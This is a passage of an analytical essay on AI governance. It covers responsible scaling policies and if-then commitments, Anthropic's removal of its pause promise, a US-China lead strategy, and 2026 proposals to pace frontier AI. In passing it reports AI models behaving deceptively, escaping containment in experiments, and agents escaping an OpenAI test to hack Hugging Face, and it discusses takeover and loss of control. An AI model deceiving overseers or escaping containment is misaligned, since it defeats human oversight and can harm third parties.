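METR presented the policies as acceptable both to people who expected catastrophe and to people who thought that fear premature, because development would stop if dangerous capabilities appeared and continue otherwise. Karnofsky likewise argued that people can agree on what to do when a danger arrives without agreeing on whether it is close.

If-then commitments work for people who disagree about when danger will come, but do much less for people who disagree about whether a test will reveal it in time. The MIRI researchers who drafted the treaty for a halt think nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so a rule that waits for a measurement gives them little comfort. METR itself set the condition that the tests be accurate enough, and warned that the science was very new.

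In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Evan Hubinger (2023) appealed more directly to supporters of a pause. He disclosed that he worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy. He had also spent three years at MIRI. He argued that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, and that if a developer writes that condition into its policy, the pause has a definite trigger and end.

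He also thought the politics were easier, because companies give up future profits more readily than present ones, and the strictest rules would apply only to later models. Governments are also good at dealing with an industry in which most firms have accepted a standard and a few are going ahead without it. Someone who wanted a full stop could use the same framework by setting thresholds that were practically impossible to meet.

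Hubinger's plan depended on distinguishing capability tests, which measure whether a model could do something if it tried, from safety tests, which measure whether it would try. He believed that careful developers could already run capability tests reliably. Nobody knew how to run a safety test reliably, and he expected that doing so would take tools for understanding a model's inner workings. He therefore wanted the policies to leave an explicit blank where the safety test belonged. Under his plan, models that might be capable of taking over would be held back until researchers filled that blank, and by then governments would have made the rules compulsory.

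Less of this has happened than Hubinger hoped. A reader who reviewed his post at the start of 2025 thought that voluntary policies alone were unlikely to make companies stop, and that the post's title could be roughly right only for policies backed by regulation, perhaps international. Hubinger answered that regulation had always been the second step of his plan. That is true, but it makes his argument mainly a case for a law, with voluntary policies as preparation for it.

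After Coxon's resignation, Hubinger conceded that Anthropic still had no plan for superintelligence. Whether his 2023 scheme would have stopped development by now depends on whether current models could attempt a takeover, and under a voluntary policy each company judges that for its own models.

### Three companies' frameworks

The Carnegie Endowment paper compares the 2024 versions of the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks. Those frameworks and Anthropic's July 2026 policy share the same basic idea but apply it in quite different ways.

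| | OpenAI, 2024 | Google DeepMind, 2024 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Four grades, from low to critical, in each of four risk categories | "Critical capability levels" | Two for weapons, one for misaligned AI in sensitive roles, one for automated research |
| Safeguards | Tied to each grade | Chosen case by case | A company plan, plus stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
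| If safeguards are missing | No release above "medium" risk; no further development above "high" | Hold back, or add other precautions | A firm promise to delay only in stated competitive situations |

OpenAI measured the last of these after accounting for its safeguards, so a model with dangerous abilities could still qualify for release if the company judged its protections good enough. Google DeepMind's wording left more to discretion, because it allowed "other precautions" instead of a stop.

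In every case the company decides. Two of the three 2024 frameworks provided for involving the board or wider staff in key decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers pose similar risks anyway.

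The people who proposed if-then commitments expected from the start that rivals would be a problem. METR suggested a clause allowing a cautious developer to continue if others were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its own scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky proposed a looser version, under which a company might drop its commitments if someone who ignored them was close to building more capable models.

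### What became of the promise to stop

Anthropic said in its first policy that its system of safety levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind (PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The company's changelog lists later changes to the policy.

The October 2024 revision kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but loosened many of the details. Anthropic replaced tests fixed in advance with a general duty to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold. It lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, and removed a fixed safety margin because the science couldn't support a precise one. It also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive online as an automatic trigger for stronger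 safeguards. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its current security standard to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders.

Many of these changes have good reasons. For example, Anthropic found that quarterly assessments left its staff too little time to improve the tests. But together the changes moved the policy from rules that outsiders could check towards arguments they would have to evaluate.

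In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and removed the general promise to stop. Firstpost reported that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In the current text, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

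A promise to delay survives in two situations, both of which involve models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

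A developer gives up the least by stopping in these situations. In a close race against careless rivals, where the temptation to cut corners is greatest, Anthropic promises only that it "would strongly consider" a pause. Close races also seem to be the norm. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

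The rewrite angered people who had treated the earlier policy as binding. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as the mast bound Odysseus. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments, but that admitting this openly was better than quietly breaking them later.

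In a copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the Effective Altruism Forum, an Anthropic employee defended the change in a personal capacity. The employee argued that the policy had always let the company revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, although it had been easy to get a different impression. METR had publicly recommended such a clause in 2023, but only for emergencies, and its version required the developer to announce that its work had become unsafe. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic's commitments ordinarily depend on what rivals do. The policy does keep part of the duty to disclose, since Anthropic must acknowledge in its published risk reports when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms.

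### A threshold met in November 2026

The new policy soon faced a test on automated AI research, the capability that worries safety researchers most. Anthropic considers its threshold met if models could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or if AI has caused a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, meaning that the company observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would otherwise see in two. In the policy's example, more computing power and better methods each normally improve models by a factor of 3 a year, for a combined factor of 9. Doubling that pace would mean a factor of 81 (9 × 9) in one year.

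On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market launch that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the filing. In October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In early November it added that this had already happened. The final version based the finding on what Anthropic expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

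A company that waits for a benchmark to show faster progress acts late, because the research behind that progress is already finished. Basing the decision on expected progress can avoid this delay, but outsiders can't check the forecast. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and that its redactions kept METR from publishing the relevant forecasts.

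Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plan is to log all critical AI-development work, have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models, fund ambitious security research, assess its models' alignment systematically, and publish the findings with outside review. These measures are substantial, but much milder than the response METR had imagined in 2023, when it named the ability to automate AI research, and so quickly bring on extinction-level capabilities, as a case where a policy might call for an indefinite pause. The two cases are not identical, because Anthropic's finding concerned faster research rather than full automation.

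Anthropic did hold back in another way. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

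Anthropic's six-week delay is the best evidence that a leading company will accept a disadvantage for safety when no law requires it. It is weaker evidence that commitments bind, because Anthropic presented the delay as a recent decision to raise its standards, and its managers could decide differently next time. It is also hard to judge how much the delay hurt the company. Six weeks matters in a close race, but Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news. The evidence would be stronger if they had fallen.

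### Companies that grade themselves

In October 2023, Siméon Campos criticized the whole approach in a post titled "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong". He argued that the policies lacked basic parts of risk management, starting with a statement of how likely a given harm may be before it becomes unacceptable. He also wanted companies to call them voluntary safety commitments so that nobody would mistake them for public policy. His post and Hubinger's both received many votes on LessWrong, and elifland lists them together there in *Responsible Scaling Policies*.

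Karnofsky's weapons example illustrates Campos's point. Its threshold is based on how likely one malicious user is to succeed, but the danger to the public also depends on how many people try. If a thousand people tried, a 1 percent success rate, well below the suggested threshold, would still lead to about ten catastrophes. Karnofsky could fairly reply that nobody has good estimates of how many would try, and that waiting for such estimates would mean having no thresholds. In 2024 he described the whole enterprise as "experimenting and prototyping".

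Another complaint is that developers move thresholds as models approach them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests that a cautious person in 2020 would have committed to pausing if a model behaved deceptively, escaped containment in a toy experiment, or acted with some independence. Models have since done all three, and development continued. Those triggers may have been poorly chosen, and it is sensible to revise one that turns out to be harmless, but a developer that gains from continuing has a reason to judge each trigger harmless once a model meets it. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, when it specified that a steady overall pace would not meet the threshold even if that pace would be much slower without AI.

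Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how much can depend on who makes the assessment. Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2, which kept it below the threshold. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated 1.97 from the report's figures, according to Zinner. The gap of 0.03 is surely smaller than the error in any such estimate. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view.

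*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also covers questions that METR raised about the risk report's methodology. Such scrutiny partly answers the charge of self-grading. METR, an outside body with access to private evidence, disagreed with Anthropic in public, which would have been unlikely without the policy. But METR could not overrule Anthropic. The policy guarantees a full outside review only when a report covers models past the automated-research threshold and withholds information that a safety researcher would consider important. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases, though that review may be private.

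Supporters of conditional scaling mostly concede that the companies need external oversight. METR wrote in 2023 that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and Karnofsky argued that developers should face stricter rules than they would choose for themselves. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties and a government power to block or reverse the release of models that fail. They disagree with Campos largely about whether voluntary commitments help bring about such rules or give governments an excuse to wait.

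### Aim, instrument and setting

The shared aim of conditional scaling is to keep safeguards ahead of dangerous capabilities while development continues. Some informed people reject this aim, including supporters of a halt, who argue that nobody will know in time which safeguards are enough. Amodei considers stopping "infeasible and undesirable", but he also says he believes AI can be built safely and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Lifland (2026) quotes this in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* while arguing for a pause as soon as possible. Amodei's statement has the form of an if-then commitment but includes no threshold or test.

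Some of the program's founders are closer to supporting a halt than their policies suggest. In *We're Not Ready*, also from 2023, Karnofsky described a pause on more capable general models, the chips most useful for training them, and the methods that would improve them. The pause would end only when it was clear how to go a little further with negligible catastrophic risk, and he thought it plausible that the right sequence of pauses and small steps could last for decades. METR said in a footnote, added after readers complained, that its staff held varying views on scaling pauses.

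An if-then commitment requires a safeguard when a test shows that a model has reached a given capability. The MIRI draft treaty would instead limit the computation used in training. Governments would have to measure capability for one and computation for the other, so they are separate instruments, though both need someone with the power to say no. Some proposals for a slower pace are also starting to use the if-then form. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a suggestion by OpenAI's chief scientist that companies adopt common capability limits and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone.

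Agreement is weakest on what the thresholds should be and what should happen when a model reaches them. Companies make different choices about both, and they often revise their thresholds. Strict enough commitments would turn conditional scaling into a halt, as Hubinger pointed out, while the loosest require little more than a published explanation of why work is continuing. Since February 2026, Anthropic has not promised to follow the strictest of its own recommendations alone, which leaves it to governments, or an agreement among competitors, to make them binding.

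## The case for keeping a democratic lead over China

People who want democracies to stay ahead in AI agree with the MIRI researchers that a country that stops alone will soon fall behind. But they doubt that China could be held to a halt, so they want the United States and its allies to be far enough ahead to slow down when it matters.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made this case in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has made it in several essays, of which *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) is the most detailed on China.

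### Why coming second looks intolerable

Amodei thinks somebody will build very powerful AI whatever any one country decides, because the recipe is simple and the rewards are enormous. If one company held back, others would build it almost as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian states would carry on, and he sees no way to make them stop.

He describes the result as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model that outperforms Nobel laureates in most fields and works at least ten times as fast as a person. He doubts that other states could defend themselves if one state's military had such a system and they had nothing like it.

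Aschenbrenner compares a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and roughly matched the coalition in troops, tanks and artillery, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours and killed 292 coalition soldiers and between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner thinks a superintelligence lead of one to three years could be as decisive, because automated researchers would make decades of military progress in a few years. He expects that advantage to defeat even nuclear deterrence, for example by locating submarines. Amodei is less sure, but he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on nuclear weapons for protection.

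The political scientist James Fearon, however, expects that countermeasures could thwart such attacks even if a superintelligence planned them, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). If he is right, coming second would be much less dangerous.

The fear of permanent dictatorship doesn't depend on who wins that argument. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. Aschenbrenner imagines robot police that obey one leader, and AI systems that check every citizen for disloyalty. He says he doesn't know which values are right, and he wants a world that can still correct its mistakes. Amodei adds that a balance of power between states would not help people under an autocracy, since they would have no powerful AI of their own.

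The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that authoritarian rule concerns how a government treats its own people, and that other countries should ask whether that government is aggressive. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites Chinese hacking of foreign companies and governments, and exports of surveillance technology to other autocrats. This is evidence of harm abroad, but it is not nearly enough to show that China would use superintelligence for conquest. Aschenbrenner admits he does not know what China's leaders intend.

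### People who want the lead for other reasons

Many Americans who want to beat China at AI are not especially worried about AI safety. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the dominant view in American politics as a wish to keep a general technological advantage. A congressional commission went further in 2024 and recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as the best people.

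Chip sales divide those who see AI as an export and want as many customers as possible from those who want a safety margin over China and so want to limit its supply. *The AI Arms Race* (2026), an opinion piece in RealClearPolicy, defends letting American companies sell AI chips to China. It says the sales harm only Anthropic, not the country or humanity, and argues that earlier restrictions pushed Chinese firms to build their own supply chains. Amodei compares the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He thinks China will build its own chip industry whatever America does, so selling it chips only helps it during the few years that matter most.

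They also tend to differ about domestic regulation. Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. Amodei wants compulsory testing of American models as well as a lead over China. Without a rule like that, it is hard to see why a lead would make anyone safer.

The safety-minded version also has supporters outside the AI companies. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, urged the United States to work with allies to secure "democratic advantage" in frontier AI. Their co-authors were Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

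### Spending the lead

The safety argument is that a leader can give up part of its lead to act more cautiously, which Aschenbrenner calls "cashing in" the lead. He expects the most dangerous period to come when AI systems are rapidly improving their successors. Developers might then need to delay by, say, six months, or to move much of their compute from improving models to aligning them. A two-year lead would give them time to do so, but he thinks that with a two-month lead, fear of China would push them ahead at full speed.

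Amodei told ChinaTalk that his old worry about racing and his wish for a lead "aren't really opposed". He argued that if the United States and China were even at every stage, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead. Anthropic adds that governments in a close race may be reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind.

Amodei's reasons for wanting a lead have shifted. In a passage from his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which the MIT physicist Max Tegmark quotes in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the purpose of the lead is to spread democracy. The passage describes an "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up quickly and keep key resources from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits with countries that backed its efforts to promote democracy. Eventually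 its adversaries would do better to join than to compete.

By January 2026 Amodei was also arguing that denying China chips for a few years would give democracies a buffer they could "spend" on building AI more carefully, while still beating the autocracies comfortably. He doesn't think the buffer could last longer, because China will eventually make its own chips.

Suppose the United States is eight months ahead of China and needs six months of safety work before it can trust its next model. If it stops improving its models while it does that work, it starts again with a two-month lead. But if China first steals or copies enough to halve the lead to four months, the same work leaves the United States two months behind.

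| Lead at the start | Lead after six months of safety work | The same, if copying first halves the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 months behind | 5 months behind |
| 8 months | 2 months ahead | 2 months behind |
| 12 months | 6 months ahead | Level |
| 24 months | 18 months ahead | 6 months ahead |

Anthropic's stated goal is a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. On these figures, a lead has to be longer than 12 months to survive being halved.

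The example assumes that China keeps a steady pace and does no safety work. If AI were speeding up Chinese research, the lead would run out sooner. The example also assumes that six months of work would be enough, though nobody knows whether it would be.

### How far ahead the United States is

In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that American systems were "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones. It called such estimates uncertain and did not explain how it reached its own. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies whose access to chips it wants to restrict, so its estimate is not neutral.

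One way to measure the gap is to count the months between the first American model to reach a given level of performance and the first Chinese model to match it. In a rough comparison of this kind in 2024, Aschenbrenner noted that the Chinese model Yi-Large appeared to match GPT-4 on LMSys, a public leaderboard, more than a year after GPT-4's release. In 2025, the MIRI researchers estimated a smaller gap of about six months. These figures are too rough to establish a trend, but they give little reason to think that the United States already has the lead Anthropic wants, since six months of safety work would use up a six-month lead.

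Comparisons of public models can also understate the American lead. They leave out models such as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026. In addition, a Chinese model trained on the answers of American ones may do better on tests than on unfamiliar work.

The gap in chips is much larger. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China catches up.

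The United States has many more chips than China, but its lead in models is only a matter of months. Anthropic blames smuggling, Chinese use of data centres abroad, and distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic may be right, but the short lead could also mean that chips matter less than it thinks. Anthropic replies that better methods are no substitute for compute, because researchers need compute to discover them.

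### Does racing create the danger?

Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions behind a race to superintelligence: that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to survive. They argue that these assumptions make racing a mistake, because China would have good reason to attack an American project before it succeeded. It might judge a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres less risky than permanent defeat.

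They consider three ways the United States might avoid this problem. China might fail to grasp what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The United States might hide its progress, but the project would need too much electricity, equipment and staff to stay secret. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but only if the race were so close that no safety margin remained.

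Racing would also make it harder to stay in control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage requires progress too fast for rivals to keep up or intervene, which leaves little time to develop new methods of control. Even if those methods worked, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country's voters and courts. Amodei shares this last worry. He lists democratic governments and AI companies among those who might misuse powerful AI, and he wants to rule out its use for mass surveillance and propaganda at home.

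Katzke and Futerman model the choice as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. Applied to the two countries, their illustrative payoffs are:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10 each | United States 0, China 2 |
| **United States races** | United States 2, China 0 | 1 each |

Let *p* be the chance that the other side holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p*, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so a side needs only a little trust in the other to prefer it.

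This result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for winning alone. If that payoff were 12, each country would do better to race whatever the other did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner and Amodei think a careful democratic victory would be worth a great deal. Katzke and Futerman think a winner might first have to survive a war, then keep control of its AI, then remain a democracy.

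They also give an example in which a rational state builds superintelligence despite the risk. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. It would count either outcome as a disaster, so it builds. An agreement would change that decision only if it brought the chance of China building one below 10 percent, which depends on whether China would sign the agreement and keep it.

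Tegmark sees even less value in winning. He calls the contest a "suicide race" because he expects companies to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it, and then both countries would lose, whichever finished first. He would develop "tool AI", meaning controllable systems for particular goals, and hold AGI back until developers could give numerical safety guarantees like those for nuclear reactors. Amodei agrees that AI might escape control but does not think this is inevitable, or even probable on theoretical grounds. One commenter on Tegmark's essay said the disagreement depends on whether losing control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. That seems right, and it explains why people who agree about most of the facts can still disagree about racing.

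Racing might also provoke China to try harder. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and the essay *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing AI as a national-security contest helps create one. Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay partly answers this. He expected China's leaders to notice AI's importance from its growing abilities and revenues, which could happen whatever Americans wrote.

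Supporters of a lead can also argue that their proposal differs from the race Katzke and Futerman describe. Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line and expects a continuing contest. If no single moment decides the contest, China has less reason to strike first, but the United States also has less reason to hurry. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. A government could restrict chip sales and guard its companies' models without building superintelligence.

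Amodei wants democracies to build powerful AI first, so the criticism still applies to him in part. It applies more fully to Aschenbrenner, who expects strong incentives for a first strike. His remedy is for America, once it is clearly winning, to offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for rules against the spread of superintelligence. But China would also have the most reason to attack at that point, so the offer would probably have to come earlier than he suggests.

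### Would anyone spend the lead, or manage to keep it?

Neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei has said exactly when a leader should slow down. Aschenbrenner offers six months only as an example, and Amodei gives no figure. A government that can't measure its lead accurately will be tempted not to slow down at all.

American frontier companies are also so close together that one pausing for six months would probably lose its place to an American rival before a Chinese one. Using the national lead to pause therefore requires a rule or agreement that covers all American developers. Amodei wants a common legal framework for this, but he wrote in January 2026 that American policymakers had largely rejected Anthropic's proposals for both chip controls and regulation. Anthropic's voluntary six-week delay is only about a quarter of the six months in the example.

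The lead could also disappear before anyone uses it. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that China could infiltrate American AI companies almost trivially, and that a spy could pass on the key methods in an hour-long phone call. Anthropic says Chinese companies have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Theft of a finished model's weights could eliminate the lead at once, and a thief who skipped the safety work might then pull ahead.

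America's advantage in chips offers some protection if a model is stolen, since the thief needs a lot of compute to run many copies or train a successor. It offers less protection against uses like hacking, where a few copies might do serious damage. Aschenbrenner proposes drastically tighter security. Katzke and Futerman reply that extreme security could put off talented staff and concentrate the work in places that are easier to attack. They also argue that China will keep pace if it can steal the technology, and will have more reason to use force if it can't.

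### How far supporters of a lead agree

Supporters of a democratic lead want democracies to reach the most powerful AI first, with enough of a margin to build it carefully. Supporters of a halt disagree, since they don't want anyone to get there yet. It is less clear whether the lead or the care takes priority. Amodei writes that taking time over safety is in "genuine tension" with staying ahead. His condition that democracies must still win comfortably suggests that the lead comes first when a country can't have both.

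Aschenbrenner and Amodei agree more on policy tools. Both want to keep advanced chips from China and secure American models against theft. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that democracies share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another, defend one another, and admit new members that reject AI-powered repression. Aschenbrenner also wants allied democracies to lead together, though he would rely more on American power to enforce safety rules abroad.

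Aschenbrenner regards two years as a healthy lead, close to the top of Anthropic's range. Neither he nor Anthropic has specified how much of the lead to give up, what evidence should trigger that decision, or who would make it. An if-then commitment could supply the trigger, and a person can support both responsible scaling and a national lead, as Amodei does.

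## Pacing the frontier: the 2026 proposals for coordinated slowing

In 2026 people inside the leading AI companies began to back a fourth proposal, which they call pacing. It means slowing the rate at which frontier models improve, by agreement among companies or states, without halting development. Like supporters of a halt, they want all frontier developers to act together. They also take from conditional scaling the idea that a developer should show its safeguards are adequate before it goes further. Some of them, including Amodei, want to slow down while keeping the American lead over China.

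### The July statement

On 28 July 2026 employees of rival AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve too fast for anyone to understand or control. They added that society might need to buy time, but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow the whole frontier. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

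The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, said he did not know whether or when slowing down would be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for doing so.

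On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped one of its closed tests and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The disclosure helped prompt both the statement and the plan Amodei published in September.

The statement had about 1,130 signatories shortly after its release and 1,224 a day later, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Fist and Khan, two policy analysts, later put the number above 1,300. Mowshowitz also reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared first-day signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn.

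| Company | Signatories | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

About 4 percent of staff at these companies had signed. The rest may have disagreed, been indifferent or not heard about the statement in time, so the count is weak evidence of what ordinary staff think. Senior people signed at a much higher rate. The senior signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. Mowshowitz noticed that Elon Musk's xAI was missing, although Fist and Khan later described the signatories as coming from every American frontier company.

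Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. OpenAI was more guarded, saying that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters the company had helped shape the wording. The companies' support makes it hard to see the statement as a staff revolt. One reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on managers, but that this one was meant to change government policy, which the reader thought unlikely to succeed. Another, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that such letters are very useful because a credible public signal gives policymakers cover to act.

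### Amodei's plan

On 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, turned the July request into a plan. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, since current models are much more worth studying than those of 2023. The plan has three steps:

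1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives a team from an outside body, such as METR, the kind of continuous access that employees have. The team checks that the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and helps to assess how the company trains its models as well as the finished models.
2. Coordination among democracies. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
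3. Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The steps don't have to happen strictly in this order. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on its own and called on governments to require other companies to do the same. It did not promise to slow down alone at that point.

According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the evaluators will come from several organisations and have access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams. They will monitor how much AI research AI itself does, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Any agreement on pace would need this information, because a company could otherwise claim to be slowing down while its models did more and more of the research. But the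 evaluators' role is to verify and report, and Anthropic has not said that they could order it to stop. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors usually have the backing of a public authority, while METR has only the access that companies grant it.

Other company leaders quickly agreed with him. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Musk posted "Dario is right" and that Altman told employees OpenAI was considering slowing development. Martin writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had all publicly agreed within 24 hours. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already supported having the ability to slow down, according to a Google researcher's comment on the July statement.

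Agreeing with an essay is easier than slowing down, and Altman told staff only that OpenAI was considering a slowdown. But OpenAI had delayed the launch of its Astra model the week before to strengthen safeguards, and Altman said that safety concerns would also delay the company's stock-market launch.

Martin and Axios both call the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma. If they are right, embedded evaluators won't be enough, because in that game each side does better by racing even when it knows the other has slowed down. Someone would have to punish companies that broke the agreement. But if the companies would rather slow down together than win alone, they are in the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, and reliable evidence about their rivals might be all they need. The companies' public statements fit the trust dilemma better, although a company that intended to cheat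 would say the same things.

Five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California had already asked companies not to wait for a government agreement. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, published on 3 September, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on the companies to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the companies would negotiate jointly and third parties would verify. The legislators said it should not replace state, federal or international action, but that AI was probably moving faster than governments could.

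### What would a speed limit measure?

A limit on the pace of AI needs a definition of pace, and by late November there were several rival ones.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, listed principles for American legislation, including a waiting period before a company could use a new frontier model to help build the next one. According to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, while Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days for the law.

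The difference between those numbers matters most if AI research becomes very fast. If each model built its successor almost instantly once the wait was over, a 14-day wait would still allow 26 generations of models a year, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow four to six. If a company instead produces a new model every four months, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most about 12 percent, compared with 50 to 75 percent for the longer waits. Anthropic's own rule therefore probably slows the company little at present, and would mainly limit runaway self-improvement.

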